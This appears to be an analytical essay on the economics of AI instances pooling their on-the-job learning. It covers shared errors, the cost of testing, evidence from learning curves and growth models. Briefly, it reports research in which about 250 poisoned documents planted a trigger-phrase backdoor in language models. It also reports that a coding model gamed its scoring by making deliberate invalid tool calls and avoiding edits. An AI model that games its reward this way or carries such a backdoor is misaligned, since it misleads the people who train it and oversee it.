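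A small number of malicious records can compromise a model even when it is trained on a very large pool. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Roughly the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text. Fraud involving false invoices is subtler than producing gibberish, so it could require a quite different number of documents.

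A developer could require that several unconnected firms teach a lesson before accepting it. This would stop many attacks and protect many secrets, but it would also keep out a lesson from a single firm, such as a bookkeeper's explanation, until other firms had taught the same one.

### Shared errors and the cost of testing

Pooling also makes mistakes happen together. Suppose a thousand firms each use a separately trained AI accountant, and each accountant has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. About ten firms will file wrong returns, and it is almost impossible that all thousand will. If the accountants share one model with the same 1% chance, there will usually be no wrong returns, but one time in a hundred every firm will file one. Sharing a model leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes an error at every firm far more likely. However, the developer can correct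 a shared mistake everywhere at once.

Composer shows how a training signal can produce such a mistake. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never lowered its score. At another stage, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. A harmful habit in an AI accountant, such as putting off difficult invoices until the next quarter, might take longer to notice.

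Cursor runs automatic tests before each release. They fit into its five-hour cycle because a computer can check much of the work. But according to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before an update may no longer be valid after it.

The rarer a serious error is, the more tests it takes to show that a model stays below a given error rate. To be 95% confident that a model makes a certain error less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer that releases a new version every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. Testing each of them this way would take more than 52 million trials. If a bookkeeper spent five minutes checking each trial, a single version would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

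In practice, a developer would rerun only some of the tests after a small update and try the new version on a few customers first. It would also have to compare each version with a fixed standard, not just with the previous one. In Foundry, according to Dotson, each improvement becomes the baseline for the next. If a test allowed each version to be 0.5% worse than the last, the model could be 39% worse after a hundred updates, even though every update had passed.

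Less frequent updates would require less testing. With weekly releases, meeting the same standard would take about 1.6 million trials a year, but the other 999 firms would wait up to a week longer for the bookkeeper's lesson.

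## How much each further instance adds

A developer that could merge lessons perfectly would still have to decide how many instances are worth learning from. Patel doubts that a millionth AI consultant would add much. In his December 2025 essay, he guesses that improvement may follow a power law in the number of instances, as it does with computing power in pre-training.

Under a power law, each doubling of the number of instances removes the same percentage of the remaining errors. If a doubling removes 10% of them, halving the errors takes about 100 times as many instances, and halving them again takes another hundredfold increase. Patel says a power law is as weak as exponential growth is strong, which is one reason he doubts that the first company to make progress on continual learning would leave its rivals behind.

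### A model of unseen cases

A simple model shows where such a power law could come from, though it is only an illustration and its numbers don't come from real accounts. The model ranks every kind of situation an accountant might meet from the most common to the rarest, and gives the $k$th a probability proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1. An ordinary invoice is near the top of the list, a supplier that deducts a credit without mentioning it is further down, and one that bills twice because it has just merged with another company is further down still. A larger $a$ concentrates more of the probability on the common situations.

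After $n$ invoices, the accountant has probably met most situations that have a probability above $1/n$. These are the ones ranked up to about $K = n^{1/a}$. The rarer situations have a combined probability proportional to $K^{-(a-1)}$, so

$$\text{share of future cases not yet seen} \propto n^{-(a-1)/a}.$$

Marcus Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind, derived the same exponent in a 2021 analysis of toy models of learning.

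Suppose that after a year of working alone, an AI accountant still finds 10% of its invoices unfamiliar. If it had shared a year's experience with other accountants, the figure would be lower:

| Accountants in the pool | $a = 2$ | $a = 1.5$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Pooling what a million accountants learn cuts the unfamiliar share 1,000-fold when $a$ is 2, but only about 3.5-fold when $a$ is 1.1. Yet expanding the pool from a thousand accountants to a million helps more when $a$ is 1.1. It removes 2.5 percentage points, compared with only 0.31 when $a$ is 2, where a thousand accountants already leave hardly anything to learn.

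A larger pool also has more members to benefit from each discovery. Suppose every accountant handles 10,000 invoices a year. When $a$ is 1.1, the thousandth accountant's experience reduces the number of unfamiliar invoices across the whole pool by about 49 in the following year, and the millionth's reduces it by about 26. The millionth therefore still adds more than half as much as the thousandth, which is more than Patel's doubt would suggest. When $a$ is 2, the reductions are 16 for the thousandth and about half of one invoice for the millionth.

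All these numbers are small compared with the 10,000 invoices that each accountant processes. In this model, a firm would want the millionth accountant mainly for the work it does, since what it teaches the others would add little.

How much each further instance adds depends heavily on $a$, which probably differs between jobs. In English text, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/k$, so rare words keep turning up however much one reads. Unfamiliar cases may turn up far less often in routine bookkeeping than rare words do in English text, and more often in consulting.

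### What the model leaves out

In the model, every lesson is useful everywhere. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel lists things a worker has to learn about a particular organisation, such as how its parts fit together, how its projects usually fail and how to cooperate with the people there. If 4 of the lone accountant's 10 percentage points come from lessons like these, a perfect pool of any size still leaves 4% of invoices unfamiliar. Once the pool is large enough, the firm's accountant would learn more from another month at the firm than from another million colleagues elsewhere.

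The model also assumes that the probability of each situation never changes. Suppose a tax authority introduces a rule that affects one invoice in a million. An accountant working alone would meet it about once a century, a thousand accountants would meet it ten times a year, and a million would meet it 27 times a day. A large pool can therefore be valuable because it learns sooner, even where a smaller one would eventually learn the same things.

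Rare cases can also matter more than common ones. A $20 mistake on every tenth invoice costs an average of $2 an invoice. A fraud that appears on one invoice in 100,000 and costs $500,000 averages $5 an invoice. A firm would therefore gain more from a pool that had learned to recognise the fraud than from one that had learned to avoid the mistake, even though learning to recognise the fraud would barely change the share of unfamiliar cases. But the pool can only learn from frauds that somebody detects.

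Finally, the model overstates the value of further instances by ignoring the accountants' ability to generalize. It counts a situation as new until one of them has met it, but a good accountant can often work out an unfamiliar case from general principles. The better an AI system is at this, the less it gains from having a million copies. The model also understates the value of further instances by assuming that one example is enough to learn from, which isn't true of current methods for training weights.

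### Learning from other chip makers

In several industries, economists have measured how much one producer's experience helps another. Memory chips are a useful case because producers waste so many at first. As many as 90% of a new type of chip may be faulty initially, but with experience the figure can fall below 10%.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. They estimated how much each firm learned from its own output and how much from everyone else's. A simplified version of their measure of experience is

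$$E = Q_{\text{own}} + \theta\, Q_{\text{others}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of chips made so far and $\theta$ is how much a chip made elsewhere counts compared with one of the firm's own. Costs fell by about 20% each time $E$ doubled, and $\theta$ was about 0.3, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad.

A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together had typically made more than three times as many chips as it had, so they added more to its experience than its own production did. If a firm has made 1 million chips and its rivals 10 million, $E$ is 4 million, and the firm's costs are 36% lower than if it had learned only from its own chips. Pooling all experience would raise $E$ to 11 million and cut costs by another 28%.

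If AI instances learned along the same curve, pooling that lost some of their experience would still achieve most of the cost reduction of perfect pooling. With $\theta$ at 0.3, each of a thousand AI accountants would have 301 units of experience instead of 1,000, and its costs would be 16% of a lone accountant's, compared with 11% if nothing were lost. This assumes that the curve continues over a thousandfold increase in experience and that all thousand do similar work, as the chip makers did.

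The estimates are also indirect, because Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs and inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. Other reasonable assumptions give values of $\theta$ from about 0.2 to 0.4. For one generation of chips, allowing for steady progress over time cut the estimated learning rate from 18% to 1%, which shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of experience from other improvements.

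They also could not tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers might have taken it with them when they changed jobs, or firms might have traded it. Goldberg and Juhász also find large spillovers between countries in more recent semiconductor data, and attribute them partly to customers and suppliers that work with several manufacturers. They stress that firms choose whether to share. The value of $\theta$ therefore partly reflects what competitors allow each other to learn, and a developer with access to every instance's records might do better.

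Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge from one generation of memory chips helped substantially with the next in only two of seven generations. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. If the amount of learning that carries over differs between two kinds of memory chip, a single figure for how well lessons pass between occupations would mean little.

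### Learning from other shipyards

American shipyards in the Second World War had more reason to help one another than competing chip makers did. In *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, Thornton and Thompson (2001) found that learning from other yards may have raised productivity more than learning from a yard's own experience. They also found that each yard's experience helped the others only a little. Both can be true because a small share of a very large total can still be large, as it was for chip makers.

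Measured improvement can have causes other than learning. The best-known wartime evidence comes from Liberty ships, cargo ships that many yards built to a standard design. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) showed that the estimated learning rate depended on whether the analysis accounted for investment in the yards. Part of the productivity gain also came from letting the ships' quality fall. An AI accountant could likewise appear to learn quickly if it processed more invoices each day by checking them less carefully.

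Ownership can matter as much as distance. In a 1995 study of 36 pizza shops, Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple found that shops learned only from the experience of other shops with the same owner, even though all of them belonged to the same chain and sold much the same pizza. Shops with the same owner had regular contact through meetings, phone calls and shared staff, so the difference may reflect communication more than the relevance of the lessons. AI instances would have a clear advantage in communication if their owners permitted the exchange.

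### What a second shift inherits

The closest human equivalent of starting another instance may be adding a second shift at a factory. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a year. For each car, the plant's computers recorded several hundred operations and any problems with them. The plant had just introduced a redesigned car and a new way of organising the work, so its staff had a lot to learn.

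At a car assembly plant, average defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in the first eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 by the end of the year. Each tenfold increase in the number of cars built roughly halved the defects. A fifth of the assembly stations caused more than 80% of the defects. If AI accountants' mistakes are similarly concentrated, a modest number of instances would find most of them.

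The second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent only one week watching their colleagues, yet they made no more defects than the first shift from the beginning, and 5–10% fewer over the year. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of what the first shift had learned was in the plant's equipment and organisation, where any worker could benefit from it. They also found that absences had little effect on defects.

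This supports the view that an AI accountant could get much of its experience from good files and tools, without any change to its weights. It also shows that a newcomer can inherit nearly everything when the job and the equipment are the same, but not whether the newcomer adds anything. Levitt and colleagues found little direct evidence that either shift learned from the other's experience once both were running. However, the two shifts' output rose together, and the data couldn't separate their effects well.

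Starting a new product went much less smoothly. The plant later introduced two more cars built on the same platform. Model 2 began with many more defects than Model 1 had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. Model 3 was a specialised version of Model 1, but still averaged 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with 8 for the other two. Its launch also raised defects on Model 1 by almost 30%, perhaps because it took people away from solving Model 1's problems.

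A thousand AI accountants at one large company would resemble extra shifts making the same product at a factory. Accountants at a thousand different companies would be more like a factory that makes a thousand different products, where lessons from one can help with the others but each also brings new problems. Factory managers can pay attention to only so many product launches, but this limit may matter less for software.

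### When experience goes stale

Pooling is less valuable if the lessons don't last. In a 1990 study of Liberty ship production, Argote, Sara Beckman and Epple estimated that shipyards lost about a quarter of their accumulated knowledge every month. At that rate, about 3% would remain after a year without production. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, but seemed to learn nothing more from other yards once they began building ships.

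Later research casts doubt on such rapid forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used records from the National Archives to estimate a much lower rate, which may well be zero. The Minneapolis Fed similarly reports that shortages of labour and parts explain much of a rise in aircraft production costs that economists had blamed on forgetting.

Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant lost 3–7% of its experience each week, although allowing for this barely improved their model's fit. If the plant keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its experience from one week to the next and builds $q$ cars a week, then

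$$E_{t} = \delta\,(E_{t-1} + q),$$

which levels off at $\delta q/(1-\delta)$. With their estimates of $\delta$, the plant never has more than about 13 to 28 weeks' worth of useful experience, however long it operates.

AI accountants don't resign or retire, so they would avoid one cause of forgetting. But their knowledge could still go out of date as suppliers change their habits and governments change tax rules, and new training can overwrite old lessons. If an accountant's experience went stale as quickly as the plant's, ten years of work would give it little advantage over one year. A larger pool would still help, because a thousand accountants would have a thousand times as much recent experience as one, and that benefit would last as long as conditions kept changing.

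### Why more experience may teach nothing

*Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) reviews evidence that experience leads to improvement only if somebody uses it well. Across more than 100 studies, unit costs after a doubling of output ranged from 55% to 108% of their previous level, so some organisations got worse. These differences compound in a large pool of experience. A thousandfold increase in experience is about ten doublings, which would cut costs to 11% of their starting level if each doubling saved 20%, but only to 60% if each saved 5%.

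One study in the review looked at 120 problems nurses met at work. In 92% of cases, the nurses fixed the immediate problem without looking into its cause. They were busy, and they took pride in coping alone. An AI accountant that corrects the $9,000 entry and moves on to the next invoice would be doing the same, and a million such accountants could do this without producing a lesson to share.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 1998 paper by Hatch and Mowery, attributes the industry's learning curve to engineers' deliberate work on reducing faults, not simply to production volume. It also found that some knowledge applied only to the site where engineers had developed a process, and was lost when the process moved elsewhere.

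A company can struggle to copy its own success at other sites. Lapré describes a tyre cord maker that ran one production line as a laboratory, where staff tested improvements and worked out why they succeeded. The same approach gave disappointing results at the company's other plants, which lacked support from managers and the mix of knowledge needed to solve problems that crossed departments. Copies of an AI team would bring their knowledge with them, but they might still need the cooperation of people at each new site.

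Some variety can make experience more useful. In an experiment that Lapré cites, people learned faster from a mixture of related tasks than from repeating one task or doing unrelated ones. If the same is true of AI, an AI accountant would learn more from a copy working in a supplier's billing office than from another copy in an identical accounts department. However, training a neural network on related tasks can also make it worse at tasks it has already learned.

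### Passing on the best workers' methods

An AI system has already spread experience between human workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during customer conversations, using patterns learned from past ones, especially those of the best agents.

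Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained the most, and assisted agents with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant made weaker agents' messages more like those of stronger ones, which suggests it was passing on what the best agents did.

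This is good evidence that a model can extract useful habits from many people's work and teach them to others. It is weaker evidence about a pool of AI instances, because the gain came largely from differences in skill between the human agents, and identical copies start with the same skill. The assistant did little for the best agents, so it mostly spread the methods they already had. The study also compared agents with and without the assistant, so it can't show how much better the advice would have been with ten times as many conversations to learn from.

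Copies could develop different methods as they worked, and the developer could then spread the best one, but this too has diminishing returns. If the quality of the methods follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many attempts would increase the best method's lead over the average by only about half. The developer would also have to identify the best method, and with a million candidates, the one that scores highest may have done so by luck.

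### How to measure it in AI systems

Cursor compared two versions of its Tab model. The comparison shows a gain from experience, but showing how that gain changes with the number of users would take more than two data points. Epoch AI's board-game tests varied the amount of practice, but each model learned from its own games, not from those of other instances.

A developer could directly measure how much further instances add by training copies of one model on records from 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 randomly chosen instances, then testing them at firms that had contributed no records. If the error rates were 10%, 8% and 6.4%, each tenfold increase would remove a fifth of the remaining errors, and halving the error rate would take about 1,300 times as many instances. Testing the same models at firms that had contributed records would show how much of the improvement was specific to those firms.

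It would also need to separate the effect of the number of records from the effect of the variety of workplaces. One model could learn from a million records at 100 firms, and another from a million records at 10,000 firms. If the second did no better at new firms, the developer could get the same benefit from a few large customers. If it did much better, the model would be learning things from additional workplaces that it could not learn from more work at the old ones.

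## How much economic output could rise

How much economic output could rise depends on how much each additional AI worker teaches the others, what people do once AI has taken over their work, and what else firms need before they can sell more. Estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an economy that doubles every year.

### What wages can and can't show

In his December 2025 essay, Patel writes that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions a year on AI that could do the same work. He gives no source for the total, but a rough check is possible. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers, so pay for all jobs totals about $60 trillion. Knowledge workers would have to receive a third of that to earn $20 trillion.

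Patel's total is plausible if it covers all managers, teachers, doctors, engineers and office staff. In Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy counts only work that someone could do from home, and guesses that it makes up 10–20% of the economy. If it makes up the same share of pay, the people who do it earn $6 trillion to $12 trillion. Patel's total therefore needs the broader definition.

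AI companies earn far less than that, though the gap is closing. Patel wrote that their revenue was one ten-thousandth of the wage bill, which was an exaggeration even then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with combined revenue of $30 billion a year. The $20 trillion wage bill is about 700 times that. By August their combined revenue had reached a rate of $105 billion a year, which cut the ratio to about 190.

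Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). It took in another $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth was slower than before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

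OpenAI's annualized revenue figure is also less certain than it looks, because the company adds projected customer usage to its subscription income. In October, Mills (2026) put the figure $20 billion below earlier reports (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

Even if AI could do all knowledge work, AI companies wouldn't collect the whole wage bill. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year and an AI can do her entire job. A developer with no competitors could charge nearly $60,000 a year for it. If several developers sold equally good AIs, competition would push the price down towards the cost of the computing.

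*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a conversation between Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives some idea of that cost. Dwarkesh Patel supposes that a gigawatt of computing could sustain about a million AI white-collar workers. Dylan Patel says a gigawatt usually rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Each AI worker would then cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, so the bookkeeper's $60,000 would be replaced by revenue a sixth to a quarter as large.

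The wage bill doesn't measure added output, because a firm that replaces its bookkeeper with an AI accountant still processes the same invoices. Output rises if the bookkeeper moves to other useful work. If that work produces $50,000 a year, the economy gains about that much, minus the value of what the chips could otherwise have produced. If she finds no other work, the economy gains almost nothing.

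But the gain could exceed the wage bill, because firms would buy work they would never pay a person to do. A wholesaler might have an AI accountant compare every supplier's prices every day. Nobody earns a wage for this now, so it doesn't appear in Patel's total.

### Increasing returns from copying

Output could also grow faster than the number of chips, according to Epoch AI, because a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every human bookkeeper needs separate training. Let $T$ be the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model, $I$ the amount it uses to run copies, and $f(T, I)$ the work the copies produce.

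The derivation needs two assumptions. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to $I$. A developer can also make up for less training by spending more on each task. For example, a poorly trained accountant could draft several entries for the same invoice, check each one and keep the best. If the developer divides the training by $x$, it needs $x^c$ times as much computing to get the same work done:

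$$f(T, I) = f(T/x,\; I x^c).$$

This holds for any $x$, including $x = T$, which gives

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\; I T^c) \propto I\,T^c.$$

Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests that $c$ is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. A developer that doubles its chips can double both $T$ and $I$, which gives $2^{1+c}$ times the output. If $c$ is 1, twice as many chips do four times as much work, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient.

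In practice, developers can trade training against running costs only over a range of a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the result still holds under this restriction as long as the ratio of $T$ to $I$ stays within certain limits. The gains can't continue forever, though, because every task takes some minimum amount of computing. Once an AI accountant books every invoice correctly and cheaply, more training brings no further improvement. The calculation also assumes that prices stay fixed, but the capacity to process four times as many invoices is worth much less than four times as much to firms that have no more invoices to process.

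Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI makes the chips as well. If $K$ is the number of chips and the economy uses a fraction $q$ of them for training, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} \propto (1-q)\,K\,T^c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK.$$

More chips produce a better model, which produces chips faster. Dividing Epoch AI's first equation by its second shows that $K$ eventually grows in proportion to $T^{1+c}$. When $c$ is 1, doubling the number of chips therefore raises both $T$ and the growth rate by about 41%, so if one doubling took a year, the next would take about eight and a half months. This is slower than the acceleration in Epoch AI's informal description, where $T$ doubles whenever $K$ doubles. In that case, the growth rate would also double when $c$ is 1.

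This model has no other scarce inputs. Its chips never wear out, and AI can make more of them without waiting for power stations or factories to be built. The model therefore shows why copying could make growth accelerate, but not how long the acceleration would last in an economy that needs power stations and factories.

### What pooled experience would add

In Epoch AI's model, running copies of an AI accountant doesn't improve it. To improve it, the developer has to set chips aside for training, and those chips can't do any accounting. If the copies pooled what they learned, their ordinary work would supply new training material, so running more of them would improve the AI.

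To see how much this might add, suppose that output is proportional to $I E^b$, where $E$ is the experience available to each accountant. Arrow's figures for aircraft correspond to a $b$ of one-third. If the accountants learn separately, then doubling their number leaves $E$ unchanged and only doubles the output. If they pool everything, $E$ eventually doubles too, and output rises by

$$2 \times 2^{1/3} \approx 2.5 \text{ times}.$$

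Pooling thus gives increasing returns even if the developer never trains a model from scratch again. The developer would still need some chips to turn the accountants' records into better weights, and $b$ could be much lower than for aircraft. If additional accountants mostly met cases that others had already learned from, $b$ might be 0.05. Doubling their number would then multiply output by 2.07, hardly more than the factor of 2 from copying alone.

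Multiplying this gain by the gain from training would also be wrong, because better training already gives a model some of what it would learn on the job. The more a developer spends on training, the less its AI accountants may have left to learn from invoices.

If lessons also went out of date, as they did at the car plant, pooling them would stop raising output soon after the number of accountants stopped growing.

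### What faster learning could be worth to firms

Beraja and Talamàs (2026) estimate in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* that faster learning by firms could double US output.

In the model, a firm builds organisational capital by learning how to do its work well, and it also finds out whether its business can survive. A new technology speeds up both. A new firm starts with know-how that would otherwise have taken it a certain number of years to build. Its founders can also tell in advance which projects would fail within that time, so they start only those that would survive. The number of projects started each year and the number of workers stay the same.

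Total output in the model is

$$Y = (zM)^{1-\nu} N^{\nu},$$

where $z$ is the average firm's know-how, $M$ is the number of firms and $N$ is the number of workers. The usual value of $\nu$ is 0.75. This means that a firm which doubles its staff without improving its know-how gets only 68% more output, because its managers have more people to direct.

Since the number of workers stays fixed, output rises only through $z$ and $M$. Beraja and Talamàs show that they can read both changes from statistics that already exist:

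$$\frac{Y_{\text{faster learning}}}{Y_{\text{today}}} = (y\,\ell)^{1-\nu}.$$

Here $y$ is the size of a mature firm relative to an average one. It measures know-how because firms in the model hire in proportion to what they know. The lifespan of a mature firm relative to an average one is $\ell$, which is also the multiple by which the number of firms eventually grows. If founders start as many firms each year as before and each lasts seven times as long, there will eventually be seven times as many firms.

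Beraja and Talamàs used US census data on individual workplaces from 2023. Workplaces more than 46 years old had about 2.7 times as many staff as the average. They had an expected lifespan of 68 years, compared with 10 for all workplaces. So the estimate is

$$(2.7 \times 7)^{0.25} \approx 2.1.$$

Once firms everywhere had adopted the technology and the economy had adjusted, output would be about twice what it would otherwise have been. The gain would recur every year, but it doesn't imply permanently faster growth. The model doesn't include the cost of adoption, and IESE Insight's *How organizational learning may determine AI’s economic impact* notes that the timing is uncertain because it depends on how quickly companies adopt AI.

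The doubling also requires new firms to start with what others take 46 years to learn. Skipping the first two years of learning raises output by 9%, the first six by 24%, and the first eleven by 37%. An AI accountant that pools what its copies learn might give a new wholesaler several years of bookkeeping experience on its first day, but bookkeeping is a small part of what makes an old firm productive, and the wholesaler would still have to learn which goods its customers want.

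More than half of the estimated gain comes from longer lifespans. They alone would raise output by 63%, compared with 28% for better know-how alone. If something else limits the number of firms, such as a shortage of people who can run one, the longer lifespans add nothing and the gain may be little more than 28%.

Founders would also have to predict failure much better than they do now. Beraja and Talamàs cite evidence that AI agents already beat experienced venture capital analysts at predicting which young start-ups survive, and some companies sell simulated shoppers for testing a product before launch. Predicting which businesses will fail over the next 46 years is much harder. Reed's argument about markets applies here, because customers may not know how they will react to a product that doesn't exist yet.

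A firm's size can also be a misleading guide to how much it knows. Young firms may be small because banks won't lend to them. If such obstacles have the same effect as a 20% tax on young firms' wages, the estimate falls from 2.1 to 1.75. But it rises to about 2.7 if higher pay leads people to work more.

In the February draft of their paper, Beraja and Talamàs estimate that faster learning would multiply the output of couriers, the industry with the most to gain, by 3.4. The multiple is 2.15 for professional services, which include accounting, and only 1.3 for building material dealers. Across industries, these estimates are almost uncorrelated with how much of the work a language model could speed up. Much of what a courier firm does is physical, so some of the doubling would need better robots, or at least AI that helps with more than office work.

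In other ways the estimate may be too low. It assumes that firms learn the same things they do now, but sooner. A pool of AI instances might discover things that no firm learns in 46 years. The estimate also leaves out the work AI itself would do, which would act like an increase in $N$. But the model shows how strongly a fixed input can limit a gain. The economy's total organisational capital rises about 19-fold, but output only doubles because the same number of workers has to staff seven times as many firms.

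### Why other inputs could hold output back

Karpathy expects economic growth to stay near 2% a year. In the interview with Patel, he says that he once looked for computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them. The first iPhone didn't have an app store, and phones gained their current abilities over many years, which spread out their effect on GDP. He expects AI to spread just as gradually. AI could still be useful, since growth might fall below 2% if new technologies stopped arriving.

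Patel replied that AI is different because it is labour itself, and that billions of AI workers would be like adding 10 billion people to the planet. He also said growth has sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy answered that computers replaced labour too, including people whose job was to do calculations, and the growth rate stayed the same.

Past technologies did only some kinds of work, so they are a good guide to AI's effect on output only if AI is similarly limited. If AI can eventually do nearly everything, the economy could grow by adding AI workers faster than it can add people.

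#### A two-input example

A simple calculation shows how much the remaining work matters. Let $A$ be work that suits AI, such as accounting and programming, and let $B$ be everything else, including driving trucks, building warehouses and approving decisions. Each accounts for half of all costs at first. Output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

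where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. It measures how easily firms can use more of one input in place of the other. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{AB}$. A thousandfold increase in $A$ then multiplies output by $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, it becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/B},$$

and the same increase multiplies output by 1.998. Even an infinite amount of AI work couldn't more than double it. A wholesaler with a thousand times as much accounting can process every invoice at once, but it can't deliver more goods than its trucks can carry.

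The result also depends on how much of the economy suits AI. The table shows how output changes after a thousandfold increase in $A$ if AI-suited work initially makes up 50% or 15% of costs. The 15% figure is the middle of Karpathy's range for knowledge work.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI-suited work is 50% of costs | AI-suited work is 15% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
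| 1 | 32 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 31 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can reach at most 1 divided by the share of costs that AI can't take over. If robots learned to drive the trucks and build the warehouses, leaving only a tenth of costs that AI couldn't take over, the limit would rise from 2 to 10. Extending AI to more kinds of work would then raise output far more than adding AI where it is already plentiful.

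The elasticity is probably lower in the short run than in the long run. This year, the wholesaler can't replace a truck with more accounting. Over ten years, it could use better planning to send out fewer half-empty trucks, choose warehouses closer to its customers, and stop stocking goods that nobody buys. Mowshowitz expects businesses to reorganise around AI, which implies that the elasticity will rise.

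#### Chips, rules and slow experiments

Some scarce inputs are slow to expand even when expanding them would be extremely profitable. In the conversation about computing, Patel estimates that $6 billion spent on chip factories produces enough chips for one more gigawatt of computing every year. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year, then over five years the first year's chips earn $500 billion, the second year's $400 billion, and so on, for a total of $1.5 trillion. Data centres, electricity and AI research would take a large share of that, but the return on the factories would still be enormous.

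Dylan Patel agrees that money will eventually bring more production, but he expects it to take years. The lithography machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips need mirrors made by the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel says Zeiss only recently accepted that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030. Each supplier hears about the demand later than its customer does, and has to believe the demand will last before it builds another factory.

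Governments can slow the rise in output further. Dylan Patel points to bans and moratoriums on new data centres in American states, and to rules that delay the release of the best models. He thinks a government might also restrict what a developer does with a model before releasing it. There may be good reasons for such rules, but they reduce the output a given technology can add in a given year.

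Experiments can be slow for reasons that no government controls. Researchers testing a new crop have to wait for it to grow, and those running a long-term drug study have to wait for the drug's effects to appear. More AI researchers could design better trials and run more of them at once, but the number of good ideas might still grow much more than the number of finished products.

### What recent growth models find

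Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why economists disagree so much. In models where AI makes it easier for machines to replace workers, growth usually speeds up because the economy can add machines to do people's work. It speeds up further in models where AI also produces new ideas. These models show what could happen if automation went far enough, while other economists study how quickly it is likely to go that far.

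Beraja and Talamàs summarise several recent estimates in their February draft. In models where AI takes over existing production tasks, including Daron Acemoglu's, it typically adds 0.05 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The gains are modest because AI affects only some tasks, firms adopt it gradually, and making one task cheaper doesn't help much if others remain expensive.

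In Charles Jones's 2025 model of AI speeding up research, the gain depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. Very large improvements in some tasks can have only a moderate overall effect, just as a thousandfold increase in accounting at most doubles output in the two-input example.

Pascual Restrepo considered the extreme case in which computing can do all economically important work. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy adds computing. It can continue as long as those additions do, but it doesn't generally become explosive. Epoch AI's model produces more dramatic growth, partly because adding computing also makes each chip do more work.

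Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which AI can automate both production and research, but everything else depends on some tasks that are hard to automate, which they call weak links. In their main estimate, output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. That adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth until 2040. The same model can produce explosive growth, but only after AI has automated far more of the weak links.

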